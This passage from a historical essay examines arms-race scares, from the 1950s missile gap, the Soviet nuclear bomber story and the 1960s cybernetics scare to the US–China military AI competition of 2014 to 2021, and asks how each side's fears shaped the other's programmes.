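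Contractors also had a stake. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that the agency's staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from him. The agency had counted only six ICBM tests. Lanphier reasoned that a new missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable, so a country about to deploy hundreds must have done more than six. A committee led by an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier was right that six tests were inconsistent with a forecast of hundreds of missiles, but the forecast was wrong, not the test count.

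In a 1968 talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, the CIA conceded that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. It blamed the impression made by Soviet successes in rocketry, and public comparisons of estimated Soviet programmes with planned American ones. The agency was judging its own work, but Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even if the estimates had been accurate.

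### Minuteman, Polaris and the Soviet build-up

After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The most important were the Minuteman missile, kept in underground silos, and the Polaris missile, launched from submarines. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, recalled in an interview held by the National Security Archive that his first responsibility was to measure the missile gap and start closing it. By 1967, according to his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 Polaris launchers on 41 submarines.

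No Minuteman was in service when the gap disappeared from the estimates in September 1961, so the belief in a Soviet lead can't explain the whole force. McNamara also bought it because the estimates were uncertain and he thought having too few weapons was an unacceptable risk. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to buy "twice what any reasonable person would say is required", according to a conversation quoted in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon. The programmes also led to successors. In a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara proposed spending $3.6 billion over five years to maintain and upgrade Minuteman, and $3.2 billion on Poseidon, a submarine missile with several warheads.

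The Soviets had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 a year later. A profile of McNamara in The New Republic put the American advantage at three or four to one and suggested that the Soviets had dropped out of the race. But they then built quickly and overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970.

There is good evidence that the Soviets were partly responding to the Americans. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which he wrote in his memoirs would have evened up the balance of power as well as protected the island. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The timing of the Soviet build-up fits that remark.

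But the Soviet missile programme began before the American scare, soon after the Second World War, with captured German rockets and engineers. The first SS-7 exploded at its test site in October 1960, before Kennedy was elected. Penkovsky called the missile gap a hoax, but he also warned in 1961 that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles because so much of their economy was working on them. Some former Soviet officials told John Hines and colleagues in the early 1990s that weapons makers were powerful enough to produce more than the armed forces had asked for. The Soviets also kept building after the Americans stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built up whether the United States built up or slowed down.

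The strategist Colin Gray (1982) took a middle position in *Understanding the Arms Race*. He agreed that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, but described each country as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons. The National Security Archive (2021) similarly concludes from declassified papers that neither side was willing to be inferior and that both sought an advantage. The American build-up probably made the Soviet one larger and faster, but it is much less likely that the Soviets would have stayed at a few dozen missiles without it.

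### The aircraft that was not nuclear

The United States began trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. A bomber with a reactor on board could in theory stay in the air for days, but the crew needed heavy shielding from the radiation. Aviation Week (1958) reported on 1 December 1958, in an article headed "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber", that the Soviets had built such a bomber first. The magazine published drawings of the aircraft with its dimensions and engine thrust, and its editor blamed American leaders for timidity and penny-pinching.

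The aircraft was the M-50, a real jet bomber but one without nuclear engines. NATO called it Bounder, and observers had seen it on the ground near Moscow. Raymond Garthoff (2016), who worked for the CIA at the time, found that the M-50 first flew in October 1959, almost eleven months after the article described it in flight. It made 19 flights on ordinary fuel before the Soviets abandoned it. Nobody has established who leaked the secret sighting or who supplied the article's other claims. One possible source, according to Ingenium, a Canadian museum organisation, is a November 1958 briefing by General Electric, which was building engines for the American programme.

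Supporters of that programme immediately used the story. Senator Dennis Chávez said that Congress would give President Eisenhower all the money he needed to fly an American nuclear aircraft. Eisenhower told reporters on 10 December that no intelligence supported the report. The following summer, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told a congressional committee that he knew of nobody in the government with reliable information about the Soviet programme. The magazine's editor replied that whether the aircraft had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", since the United States was falling behind anyway.

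Air Force intelligence had made almost as strong a claim in secret. In 1958 it dissented from two estimates, stating that the Soviets could already be flight-testing a nuclear engine. It continued to predict earlier Soviet success than the other agencies did, and none of them joined its dissents. Garthoff noticed that the estimates followed the fortunes of the American programme more closely than the little anyone knew about the Soviet one. As long as the American programme continued, officials were reluctant to dismiss the Soviet competition that helped to justify it.

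The Soviets did have a programme, and an American test flight helped to turn it from a low priority into an active project. In December 1955 the US Air Force flew a modified bomber carrying a small reactor to test shielding, though the reactor did not power the aircraft. Soviet intelligence learned of the flight and took it as a step towards a nuclear-powered bomber. In the summer of 1961 the Soviets flew a reactor on a Tu-95 bomber, also without using it for propulsion. They found that they could not shield the crew well enough and cancelled the work.

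Kennedy had cancelled the American programme in March of that year. GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, put the total cost at $1,040 million, almost all of it split between the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission. The United States had ground-tested engines and gained some knowledge of reactors and materials, but it had not built a prototype.

### Why only one scare ended in a large arms race

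Work on nuclear-powered aircraft stopped mainly because missiles worked, even though each side was responding to the other. Engineers on both sides ran into the same problem with shielding, and by 1961 both governments had long-range missiles that could do the bomber's job sooner and more cheaply. In terms of the Richardson model, the restraining effect of cost was stronger than the pressure to match the rival.

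Missiles also had wider political support than the nuclear aircraft. Sputnik had passed overhead, and Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. The aircraft depended on a few contractors, parts of the Air Force and Navy, and a congressional committee. These supporters defeated an attempt to cancel it in 1958, so fear of the Soviets probably helped keep the failing project going for about three more years, though it could not make the aircraft practical.

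After both programmes had ended, the Soviet defence minister proposed spreading a false story that the M-50 had flown with a nuclear engine. The story would have been an attempt to draw the Americans back into the race. Garthoff found no sign that anyone carried out the plan.

### Action, reaction and insurance

On 18 September 1967, McNamara gave the best-known account of how such races work. He argued that each country's build-up "necessarily" triggered a reaction by the other, whatever either of them intended. This applied to steps a country might realistically take as well as those it had already taken, so an expectation could be enough to start the process. As an example, he warned that if the United States built a heavy nationwide missile defence, the Soviets would add enough missiles to overcome it, according to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM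 Deployment* (1967). He then announced a lighter defence, officially against China.

In the same speech he defended the habit that drove the process, saying that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. The Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, he said, so the United States had insured against that with its Minuteman and Polaris missiles. He admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal.

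Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had made the case for insurance before McNamara took office. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argued that deterrence was "not automatic" but depended on how many American weapons would survive a surprise attack. Because the bombers were kept at a small number of bases, even a modest Soviet force might destroy most of them. Planners therefore had far more to lose by waiting than by overreacting. In 1974 Wohlstetter added that the Pentagon's forecasts in the years after the missile gap had usually been too low. By 1970, anyone who had relied on the reassuring estimates of the mid-1960s would have been surprised.

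That is a sound reason to buy insurance, but it doesn't settle how much or what kind. RAND's analysts thought they were being careful when they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500. They got their intelligence from the Air Force and did not know that other agencies expected far fewer missiles, so even their lower figures were too high. The kind of insurance matters because some kinds alarm a rival less. A concrete shelter protects a bomber without threatening anyone, whereas an extra bomber can also be used to attack. Kaplan reports that the Air Force accepted the measures that added aircraft and resisted the shelters. It said shelters cost too much and might not keep out radiation, but he thinks it mainly objected because they would have weakened the case for other spending.

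### Checking a warning about false races

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued from this history that governments should invest in intelligence before they invest in a race. They say experts have rushed to build terrible weapons in the false belief that a rival was ahead, and later regretted it. They accept that some rivals are dangerous and that some crash programmes are justified.

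The missile gap supports their argument, though not in every detail. They repeat former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the 1961 estimate was exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The estimate, issued that September, was 10 to 25 launchers, and the figure of four comes from later analysis. The United States had about forty ICBMs, so it was ahead on either count. They also write that the American sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs. There is stronger evidence that the scare made the American force larger, since both countries were developing these missiles before anyone spoke of a gap.

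Their other historical example is the atomic bomb, which American scientists began building for fear that Germany would have one first. Germany had a nuclear programme, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against a crash effort. Belfield and Ruhl concede that the scientists were right to start, given what they knew at the time. They list Albert Einstein among the participants, although his only part was to urge President Roosevelt to act. Their most useful point is that Soviet spies stole American designs, so a programme meant to forestall a German bomb helped the Soviet Union build one sooner.

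They then apply the lesson to AI, citing the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be impossible. They also dismiss talk of an "AI gap" with China, because the United States and its allies led in chips, influential research and talent. But that argument was about 2022, and a rival that is behind one year can catch up later. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in 1961 and more than the United States within about ten years.

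## The American fear of Soviet cybernetics, 1961 to 1966

In 1961, as the missile gap was disappearing from intelligence estimates, some American officials began to worry about a Soviet lead in computing. They feared that the Soviet Union would link its computers into a national network, use it to run the whole economy, and outproduce the West. Soviet scientists had proposed such a network, but their government never built it. The historian Slava Gerovitch tells most of the story in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009).

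### What cybernetics meant in the Soviet Union

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. The Soviet press at first attacked cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience". After Stalin's death in 1953 a few mathematicians rehabilitated it, and the word came to cover almost any use of computers or mathematical models.

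Cybernetics also sheltered researchers whose subjects had been out of favour under Stalin. Geneticists could now work on "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economists on "economic cybernetics". "Membrane technology" had been a similar umbrella term that brought in money, but cybernetics also offered protection from ideological attack. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, found that the field's leading figures could not agree on what it was.

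The boldest proposals concerned the economy, where state planners rather than markets decided what factories made. Cyberneticians described planning as a giant feedback system. Regional computer centres would collect economic data, process it and send the results back to planners and managers. The centres would then be linked to form a single automated system for controlling the national economy.

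Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, sent Khrushchev a plan of this kind in the autumn of 1959. Peters credits him with the first proposal anywhere for a nationwide computer network for civilian use. According to computer-museum.ru's *The main scientific publications*, Kitov sought support by telling Soviet leaders that the plan was a way to overcome the country's "backlog", or lag, in computers. He also sharply criticised the Defence Ministry for its slowness.

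Such plans appealed to some officials because they seemed to offer full control of information without Stalin's violence. In October 1961 the Communist Party's congress adopted a programme that listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. The Academy of Sciences' cybernetics council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* just in time for the congress.

### From Soviet promises to the White House

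CIA analysts took these promises for government policy. In August 1961 the agency's senior research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to use cybernetic control to shape "society as a whole". The agency also set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and its task force later reported that Soviet policymakers had adopted the method "on an unprecedented scale". It warned that the resulting jump in productivity might disrupt world markets.

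On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who headed the task force, took the warning to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at McNamara's house. The briefing ended when news arrived that the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba, but the officials asked him for more information. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to the president. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. He said the communist countries had a joint programme to win the East–West conflict through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it.

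On 20 October, at the height of the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviets might have whole groups of industries run by "self-teaching computers". He concluded that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". He raised the matter with the president in November. On 28 November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare what the two countries were doing.

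Ford and Schlesinger kept writing these memos during the missile crisis, and the president acted after it. This is evidence against Peters's suggestion that the crisis may have defused the scare.

### Why the scare produced only a panel

Wiesner knew the subject well, having headed electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and regarded Wiener as his mentor. In February 1963 he received a manuscript from the Hungarian émigré George Paloczi-Horvath, who called for a crash programme and predicted that the public would soon worry about a "computer-gap". Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme", but he sponsored Paloczi-Horvath's further research and the publication of a revised version.

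The panel's members could also judge the claims for themselves. The economist Kenneth Arrow had written in a letter of 1 November 1962, four weeks before Kennedy's request, that he thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research American corporations were already doing, and that nobody had worked out how to make good use of all the data the Soviets collected. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had visited the Soviet Union in 1959 with an American delegation to study its computers. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who took part in the panel's work, recalled in his memoirs that the panel had dismissed the CIA's report as "a fairy story". He added that a more alarming answer would have brought American AI research all the money it could use.

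Simon's story is flattering to the panel, which may never have delivered a final verdict. Its members met several times in 1963, but the work stopped after Kennedy's assassination that November and Wiesner's resignation. Since Wiesner and Arrow were both sceptical, Kennedy's death probably did not prevent a crash programme. But it may have prolonged the alarm, because it ended the review best placed to correct the CIA.

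A cybernetics gap also had no obvious remedy, whereas the United States could answer a missile gap by buying missiles, which the Air Force wanted and Convair made. Computer scientists and AI researchers had the most to gain, but Wiesner had put several of them on the panel, where they had to examine the claim before they could benefit from it.

### Counting computer centres

The CIA went on issuing warnings after the panel stopped meeting. In February 1964 it sent about a hundred officials a secret report on Soviet plans for a "Unified Information Net". The report suggested that architects and engineers were already drawing up plans for the network's Moscow centre, on a site the Soviets had chosen. A 1965 report predicted that regional computer centres would be connected by 1967. Ford had already spoken publicly in November 1964, telling a conference at Georgetown University that information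 techniques in government might become a new field of international competition.

The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) counted 350 computer centres that "might become nodes" in the network, up from 240 a year earlier. A footnote describes the extra 110 as centres "built or identified" during the year, so some or all of the increase could have come from analysts finding centres that already existed.

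Like the entries in *Chemical Abstracts*, the report's count of research institutes partly measured how popular a label had become. Its summary states that six new cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled the number in the country, but the details show that at least two of them, in Yerevan and Baku, were reorganised computer centres.

Elsewhere the analysts were more careful. They wrote that the Soviets were "still at an early stage" of the network, and that American visitors to a 1965 conference thought most Soviet computer control was still being planned. But they concluded that Soviet efforts showed a "marked acceleration". They also wrote that the United States had no institute devoted to modelling how societies change, and that a Soviet plan for rebuilding Tallinn relied on mathematical models, while they knew of no American city whose rebuilding did. A reader could easily have taken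 these comparisons as suggestions that the United States should do the same.

A separate CIA report in 1964 rated Soviet research on artificial intelligence about level with American work and predicted that it would advance at least as fast. The analysts relied mainly on published Soviet literature, and they took scientists' unusual freedom to debate the subject as a sign of its importance to the regime. That inference was reasonable for a heavily censored country, but a government can let scientists publish without spending much on computers for them.

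The analysts' high opinion of Soviet theory had some basis, since Soviet mathematicians were doing original work on pattern recognition that later machine learning researchers built on. The analysts had less basis for supposing that once the theories became designs, Soviet engineers "probably will be able to produce the equipment".

### An institute without a computer

The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963 to develop the economic network, began with a few crowded rooms and no computer. Its new building took more than ten years to complete. In 1967 the institute received its first computer, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, and installed it in a local high school. The Ural was too weak to run the institute's simulations, so the staff linked it to a more powerful computer at their Leningrad branch, and these two machines formed the institute's first network.

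Computers were scarce throughout the Soviet Union. Lithuania had nine in 1968, and most "computer centres" had only one computer, which was not connected to any other. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, he could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

Better machines would not have overcome the political resistance to automated planning. A system that calculated the best plan automatically threatened the officials who made plans, and they delayed it with repeated reviews and reorganisations. Factory managers also resisted because such systems threatened their ability "to control and manipulate information", according to another CIA report, on computerised management in Soviet industry.

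The institute's economists asked the Defence Ministry to share a network it was building for itself. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got none, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any. The institute soon dropped the network and concentrated on mathematical models.

In 1970, the year in Schlesinger's forecast, the cybernetician Viktor Glushkov asked for money for another national system. His request was refused on 1 October, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, which reports that the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the system as a threat to his ministry. Soviet scientists and officials kept trying until 1989 without success, according to Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*.

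### How a funding pitch became a threat

Khrushchev had boasted about missiles partly to impress foreigners, but the cyberneticians were mostly trying to persuade their own officials. They made large promises because they did not yet have the money or authority to carry them out. American analysts read these promises as a description of what the Soviet state was already doing. As the cyberneticians campaigned more enthusiastically, the analysts collected more evidence of a threat, even when the campaign was failing.

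Party language made the mistake easier to make, because a phrase that scientists had worked into an official programme looked like an order from the leadership. The CIA also drew on newspapers. Its intelligence bulletin, the *Weekly Surveyor*, relayed an East German newspaper's report that the cybernetics institute in Kiev, with 2,600 employees, was expanding to become the centre of Soviet research in the field.

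This was almost the opposite of mirror-imaging. In their 1964 report on AI, the CIA's analysts called the Soviet system "relatively monolithic", and a plan in such a country could easily have seemed certain to be carried out. They would have been closer to the truth if they had imagined Soviet ministries fighting over budgets as the US Air Force and Navy did.

### Whether the scare paid for American networks

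In his Baltic Worlds essay, Gerovitch also connects the scare to the origins of the internet. From 1963 the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) gave AI and interactive computing so much money that Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, recalled having no way to spend it all. The office later built the ARPANET, the network from which the internet developed.

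J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, had attended Wiener's discussion circle and worked with two members of the cybernetics panel. He divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office. He could easily have heard about the Soviet threat, but Gerovitch cites no document in which an official asked for ARPA's computing money because of it.

The funding also has a good explanation that does not depend on fear of Soviet cybernetics. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) traces the money to Sputnik, which led President Eisenhower to create ARPA, and to the armed forces' need for better command and control, the systems through which leaders direct their forces. Kennedy asked Congress in March 1961 to fund improvements, and ARPA decided to combine the Pentagon's computing research in one programme, which Licklider was running by 1962. He had wanted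 for years to get people and computers "really thinking together", and he believed the military needed this too.

Fear of Soviet cybernetics cannot have been the reason for creating the office, because plans for it predated Kennedy's request for a panel. The fear might still have made the office's budget easier to defend, but that budget hardly needed a national emergency to justify it. It was about $12 million in 1963, less than 5% of ARPA's total.

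The scare may even have harmed some researchers. Gerovitch argues that it associated cybernetics with communism and made federal money harder to get. Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cybernetician, recalled that officials wanted to "chase out cybernetics as fast as they could". His account may be biased because he had a stake in the field, but it fits the fact that American researchers later built their network without using the word "cybernetics".

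### Whether the alarm helped Soviet advocates

Soviet cyberneticians had earlier helped to make their field respectable by pointing to how their American rivals treated it. In a 1954 lecture at Moscow State University, the Marxist philosopher Ernest Kolman asked his audience why their enemies would spend "enormous means" on institutes and congresses if cybernetics were nonsense. In an article the next year, Kitov and two colleagues suggested that hostile Western writing about cybernetics might be a deliberate attempt to slow Soviet science.

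Neither Peters nor Gerovitch describes anyone in Moscow using the American alarm of the 1960s in the same way. The CIA's reports were secret, but Ford had spoken in public, and in 1963 an American reviewer of *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* warned in *Operations Research* that cybernetics might be one of the weapons Khrushchev meant to use to "bury" the West. Soviet advocates of a network could have quoted either, but if they did, they still did not get the network. In the Richardson model's terms, the Soviet response to the Americans was close to zero, so the American overestimate could not become self-fulfilling.

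## How American and Chinese military AI plans answered each other, 2014 to 2021

China responded much more strongly to American military AI than the Soviet Union had to the cybernetics scare. From 2015 Chinese officers and defence engineers followed American plans closely and cited them when arguing for their own programmes. American officials soon cited the Chinese programmes to argue for American ones.

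| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | The defence secretary announces what becomes the Third Offset Strategy | |
| March 2016 | Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats a champion at the board game Go | |
| May 2016 | | Ministries issue a three-year plan for the AI industry |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI | |
| April 2017 | The Pentagon sets up Project Maven | |
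| July 2017 | | The State Council issues a national AI plan |
| October 2017 | | President Xi Jinping calls for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces |
| January 2018 | A new National Defense Strategy treats China as a strategic competitor | |
| August 2018 | Congress creates NSCAI | |
| February 2019 | The White House and the Pentagon publish AI strategies | |
| March 2021 | NSCAI publishes its final report | |

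Both countries had many reasons to take an interest in AI in these years, so a later step was not necessarily a response to an earlier one. The best evidence of influence is a document in which someone on one side cites the other's plans as a reason to act.

### The American plan of 2014

On 15 November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a programme to protect the military's shrinking technological lead. Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014) lists his reasons as the rise of China and Russia, uncertain budgets, and the Pentagon's need for help from private industry. He wrote in a memo to Pentagon leaders that American dominance in key areas of warfare "is eroding", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hagel announces push to boost US military's technological edge*.

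Pentagon officials called the plan the Third Offset Strategy. To "offset" a rival's advantage is to make up for it with better technology. The United States had done this twice before, with nuclear weapons against the larger Soviet forces in the 1950s and with precision weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. Breaking Defense (2014) explained that other countries had since built their own nuclear and precision weapons, which reduced the American advantage.

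Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, did the most to carry the plan out. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that he and other planners believed China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defences while American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these weapons would make it hard for the United States to reach a war in Asia or Europe. The history, which a Pentagon office sponsored, does not examine whether intelligence agencies agreed. But China displayed long-range anti-ship missiles at a parade in September 2015, so the planners' claim had a firmer basis than the missile gap. Chinese AI played little part in their claim.

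AI became central to the American plan only gradually. The technologies Hagel named were robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. By December 2015, autonomous "deep learning" systems came first on a list of Work's priorities in MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy*. (Deep learning is based on large neural networks and is behind most recent progress in AI.) Work said that everyone on an advisory study of autonomy had told him "we can't prove it, but we believe" that AI was at an inflection point, according to a news report copied into an online forum thread, *CSBA "Third Offset" paper*.

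The word "offset" worked much as "membrane technology" had. Gentile and colleagues found that some leaders of the effort, at times including Work, did not mind which technologies the effort produced, as long as they came with new ways of fighting. Supporters promoted it as the third in a series of successes, though they had applied the "offset" label to the earlier programmes partly in hindsight, and no Soviet invasion had tested whether those programmes worked.

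Work also wanted the United States to treat China and Russia as strategic competitors, an idea that was "somewhat heretical" in 2014 but official strategy by 2018. Gentile and colleagues consider this change the plan's main success and say it is too early to know whether the new technology has offset anything.

### How Chinese military authors read the plan

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022. These were all the articles in China's largest academic database that had both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers worked at military institutes, universities or companies.

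The earliest article already cited American progress in software that helps commanders make decisions as a reason for China to feel some urgency. Chinese defence writers then showed little interest in the subject until 2015. Their interest grew quickly over the next two years, and many of them discussed the Third Offset, which they saw as an American attempt to preserve or widen a lead over China and Russia. Hagel had announced the strategy because he thought the American lead was shrinking. But Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States had released it to widen the gap, and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

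The Chinese authors generally thought the United States was ahead. They described their own military's progress as slow and used American programmes as both a benchmark and a model to copy. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon's former software chief told reporters that China had already won the AI contest.

These articles are good evidence that the Third Offset influenced Chinese defence writers, because the writers cited it. They are weaker evidence of what China's leaders decided, because they were published openly and do not state official policy. The search terms also skewed the sample towards enthusiasts, and some authors, like Wang, worked for companies that could expect to build the systems. Advocates who want funding, in Washington as well as in China, have a reason to say that their own side is behind, as Kitov did when he told Soviet leaders about their "backlog" in computers.

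A few Chinese authors were more cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI and "maximized imagination" could harm military modernisation.

### AlphaGo and the national plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best Go players. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China. Go is an ancient Chinese strategy game, and the result astonished the Chinese public and armed forces.

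The most cited of the 140 articles was about AlphaGo's military uses. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that a country could catch up gradually in older military technologies but perhaps not in AI. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because a war might not leave enough time. He named AlphaGo and an earlier Pentagon project, Deep Green, as inspirations.

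AlphaGo was a commercial project by a laboratory in London and had nothing to do with the Third Offset. Hu could have reached the same conclusion even if Hagel had never announced his plan. Because the two events came so close together, a count of articles can't show how much each mattered.

In October 2016 the White House published a federal research plan and a report on the future of AI. Many Chinese strategists thought this meant the United States was making AI a national strategy. Nine months later, China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. According to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, some analysts found the Chinese plan very similar to the American documents in both its broad aims and its policy details.

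The State Council wrote that "the world's major developed countries" were making AI a major strategy for competitiveness and security. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) quote the passage in *Talking AI into Being*, a comparison of national AI strategies. The passage is direct evidence that foreign plans in general influenced the Chinese one, but it does not mention the Third Offset or AlphaGo. The case for their influence rests on timing and on what Chinese writers were saying. A Hoover Institution essay concludes that AlphaGo and early American policy helped to prompt Chinese state support "to some extent". China's three-year industry plan of May 2016 came before the White House reports, so those reports can't have started Chinese planning.

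The national plan was mostly civilian, but it called for AI to support military command, simulated combat and defence equipment. One of its six main tasks was to integrate military and civilian work on AI.

China's armed forces expected AI to become central to war, and called this "intelligentized" warfare. Chinese strategists describe it as the stage after mechanised warfare and then "informatized" warfare, which depends on networks and precision weapons. Xi endorsed the idea in October 2017, and China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon.

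Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese armed forces, wrote in *数字化* ("digitisation"), published by The Strategy Bridge in June 2017, that the Chinese military's early thinking about AI drew on close study of American programmes, including the Third Offset. But she expected Chinese and American ideas to diverge. Some Chinese writers have since become very ambitious about AI. NDU Press (2025) describes a forecast in which AI first improves commanders' decisions, then plans whole operations, and finally dominates decisions on the battlefield.

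### Building what the enemy fears

Chinese planners had another reason to study what worried Americans. Since the 1990s the Chinese armed forces have tried to develop "trump card" weapons, which attack weak points in the networks American forces depend on. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017), in its summary of Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), traces the approach to Jiang Zemin, then chairman of China's Central Military Commission, who wanted the weapons the enemy feared most.

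Under this rule, each side buys the weapons that the other publicly says it fears. When an American admiral asks Congress for money to defend against a new missile because it could drive aircraft carriers out of the western Pacific, he also tells Chinese planners that the missile would be worth buying. In Richardson's model, each side responds to the other's forces, but a side that follows Jiang's rule also responds to what the other side says, even if nobody has spent anything yet.

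American officials have described their fears about AI openly. In May 2016 Work asked in a speech how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. It is unknown whether any Chinese planner acted on that remark. A rival that uses such fears to decide what to build can also be misled, because officials sometimes exaggerate a threat to win funding, and what they fear may turn out to be impractical, as the nuclear-powered bomber did.

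The trump card approach also shows that the exchange began before 2014. Work wanted new technology largely to counter Chinese missiles and air defences, many of which China had built to counter earlier American weapons.

Kania thought AI might prompt China to move from mainly looking for American weak points to trying to lead in new technologies in which the United States had no decisive advantage. Such a shift would be compatible with the evidence that Chinese writers wanted to copy American policies, because a country can copy a rival's research programmes and still plan to fight differently.

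### How Americans used the Chinese plan

The 2017 plan gave Americans an official Chinese document to quote. That November Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and the chair of a Pentagon advisory board, told a conference that China would catch up in AI by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He stressed that the Chinese government had said so itself, but he was presenting the State Council's goals as a forecast. CIA analysts had made a similar mistake with the Soviet party programme of 1961. The Chinese goals were more credible than the Soviet ones, though, because China had large technology companies and many skilled AI researchers.

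Congress created NSCAI in August 2018 and told it to consider foreign investment in AI, among other subjects. Schmidt became its chair and Work its vice chair. Work had been the leading advocate of the Third Offset, which had probably encouraged the Chinese programme he now helped to assess.

In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, and that the government double its civilian AI research budget each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed new institutions, including a White House technology council and an academy to train digital specialists for the government.

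The commissioners clearly used Chinese ambitions to justify these requests, but they might have asked for just as much if China had been less ambitious. Several commissioners were executives at large technology companies that could expect to benefit from more federal spending on AI, which in the model's terms is a strong domestic push.

The Chinese plan cannot have caused some of the earlier American steps. Work set up Project Maven three months before China published the plan. The project used AI to analyse drone video, and its immediate purpose was to help in the war against the Islamic State group. The Pentagon opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, partly to spread Maven's methods to the rest of the armed forces. In its February 2019 AI strategy, the Pentagon cited Chinese and Russian investment as a threat. The Hoover Institution essay also reports that concern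 about China increased calls for the American AI Initiative, a presidential order issued that same month, but the order provided no new money.

This exchange looks more like a security dilemma than a self-fulfilling prophecy, because American planners were right in 2014 that Chinese forces had become stronger. They responded with a plan that came to rely on AI, and the plan increased Chinese military interest in AI. By 2018, American officials who warned about Chinese military AI were describing a real development that their own government had encouraged. The size of the American influence is uncertain, because deep learning was advancing quickly in commercial laboratories and the Chinese armed forces would almost certainly have adopted it eventually, though perhaps later and with less urgency.

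### The same argument in four countries

Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison suggests that governments would have written about an AI race even without a military rival. They examined 14 Chinese, American, French and German documents, nearly all from 2017 to 2020. They grouped the main themes of each document and studied how those themes formed an argument.

All four governments made nearly the same argument. They first described AI as a revolution that was coming whatever anyone did. They then said their country had to adopt it to protect its economy and security, because others were competing for the lead. Finally, they said the outcome was still uncertain, so the country needed strong leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step fits badly with the first, since leaders have little to decide if the technology's path is already fixed.

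The futures the governments promised were much less alike. Chinese planners wanted AI to help maintain social order, while the Trump administration presented it as a triumph of free enterprise and American workers. President Macron of France promised a humanist AI that would serve health and the environment, and the German government emphasised manufacturing and ethics. Each government used the same story about competition to support its own vision of a future with AI.

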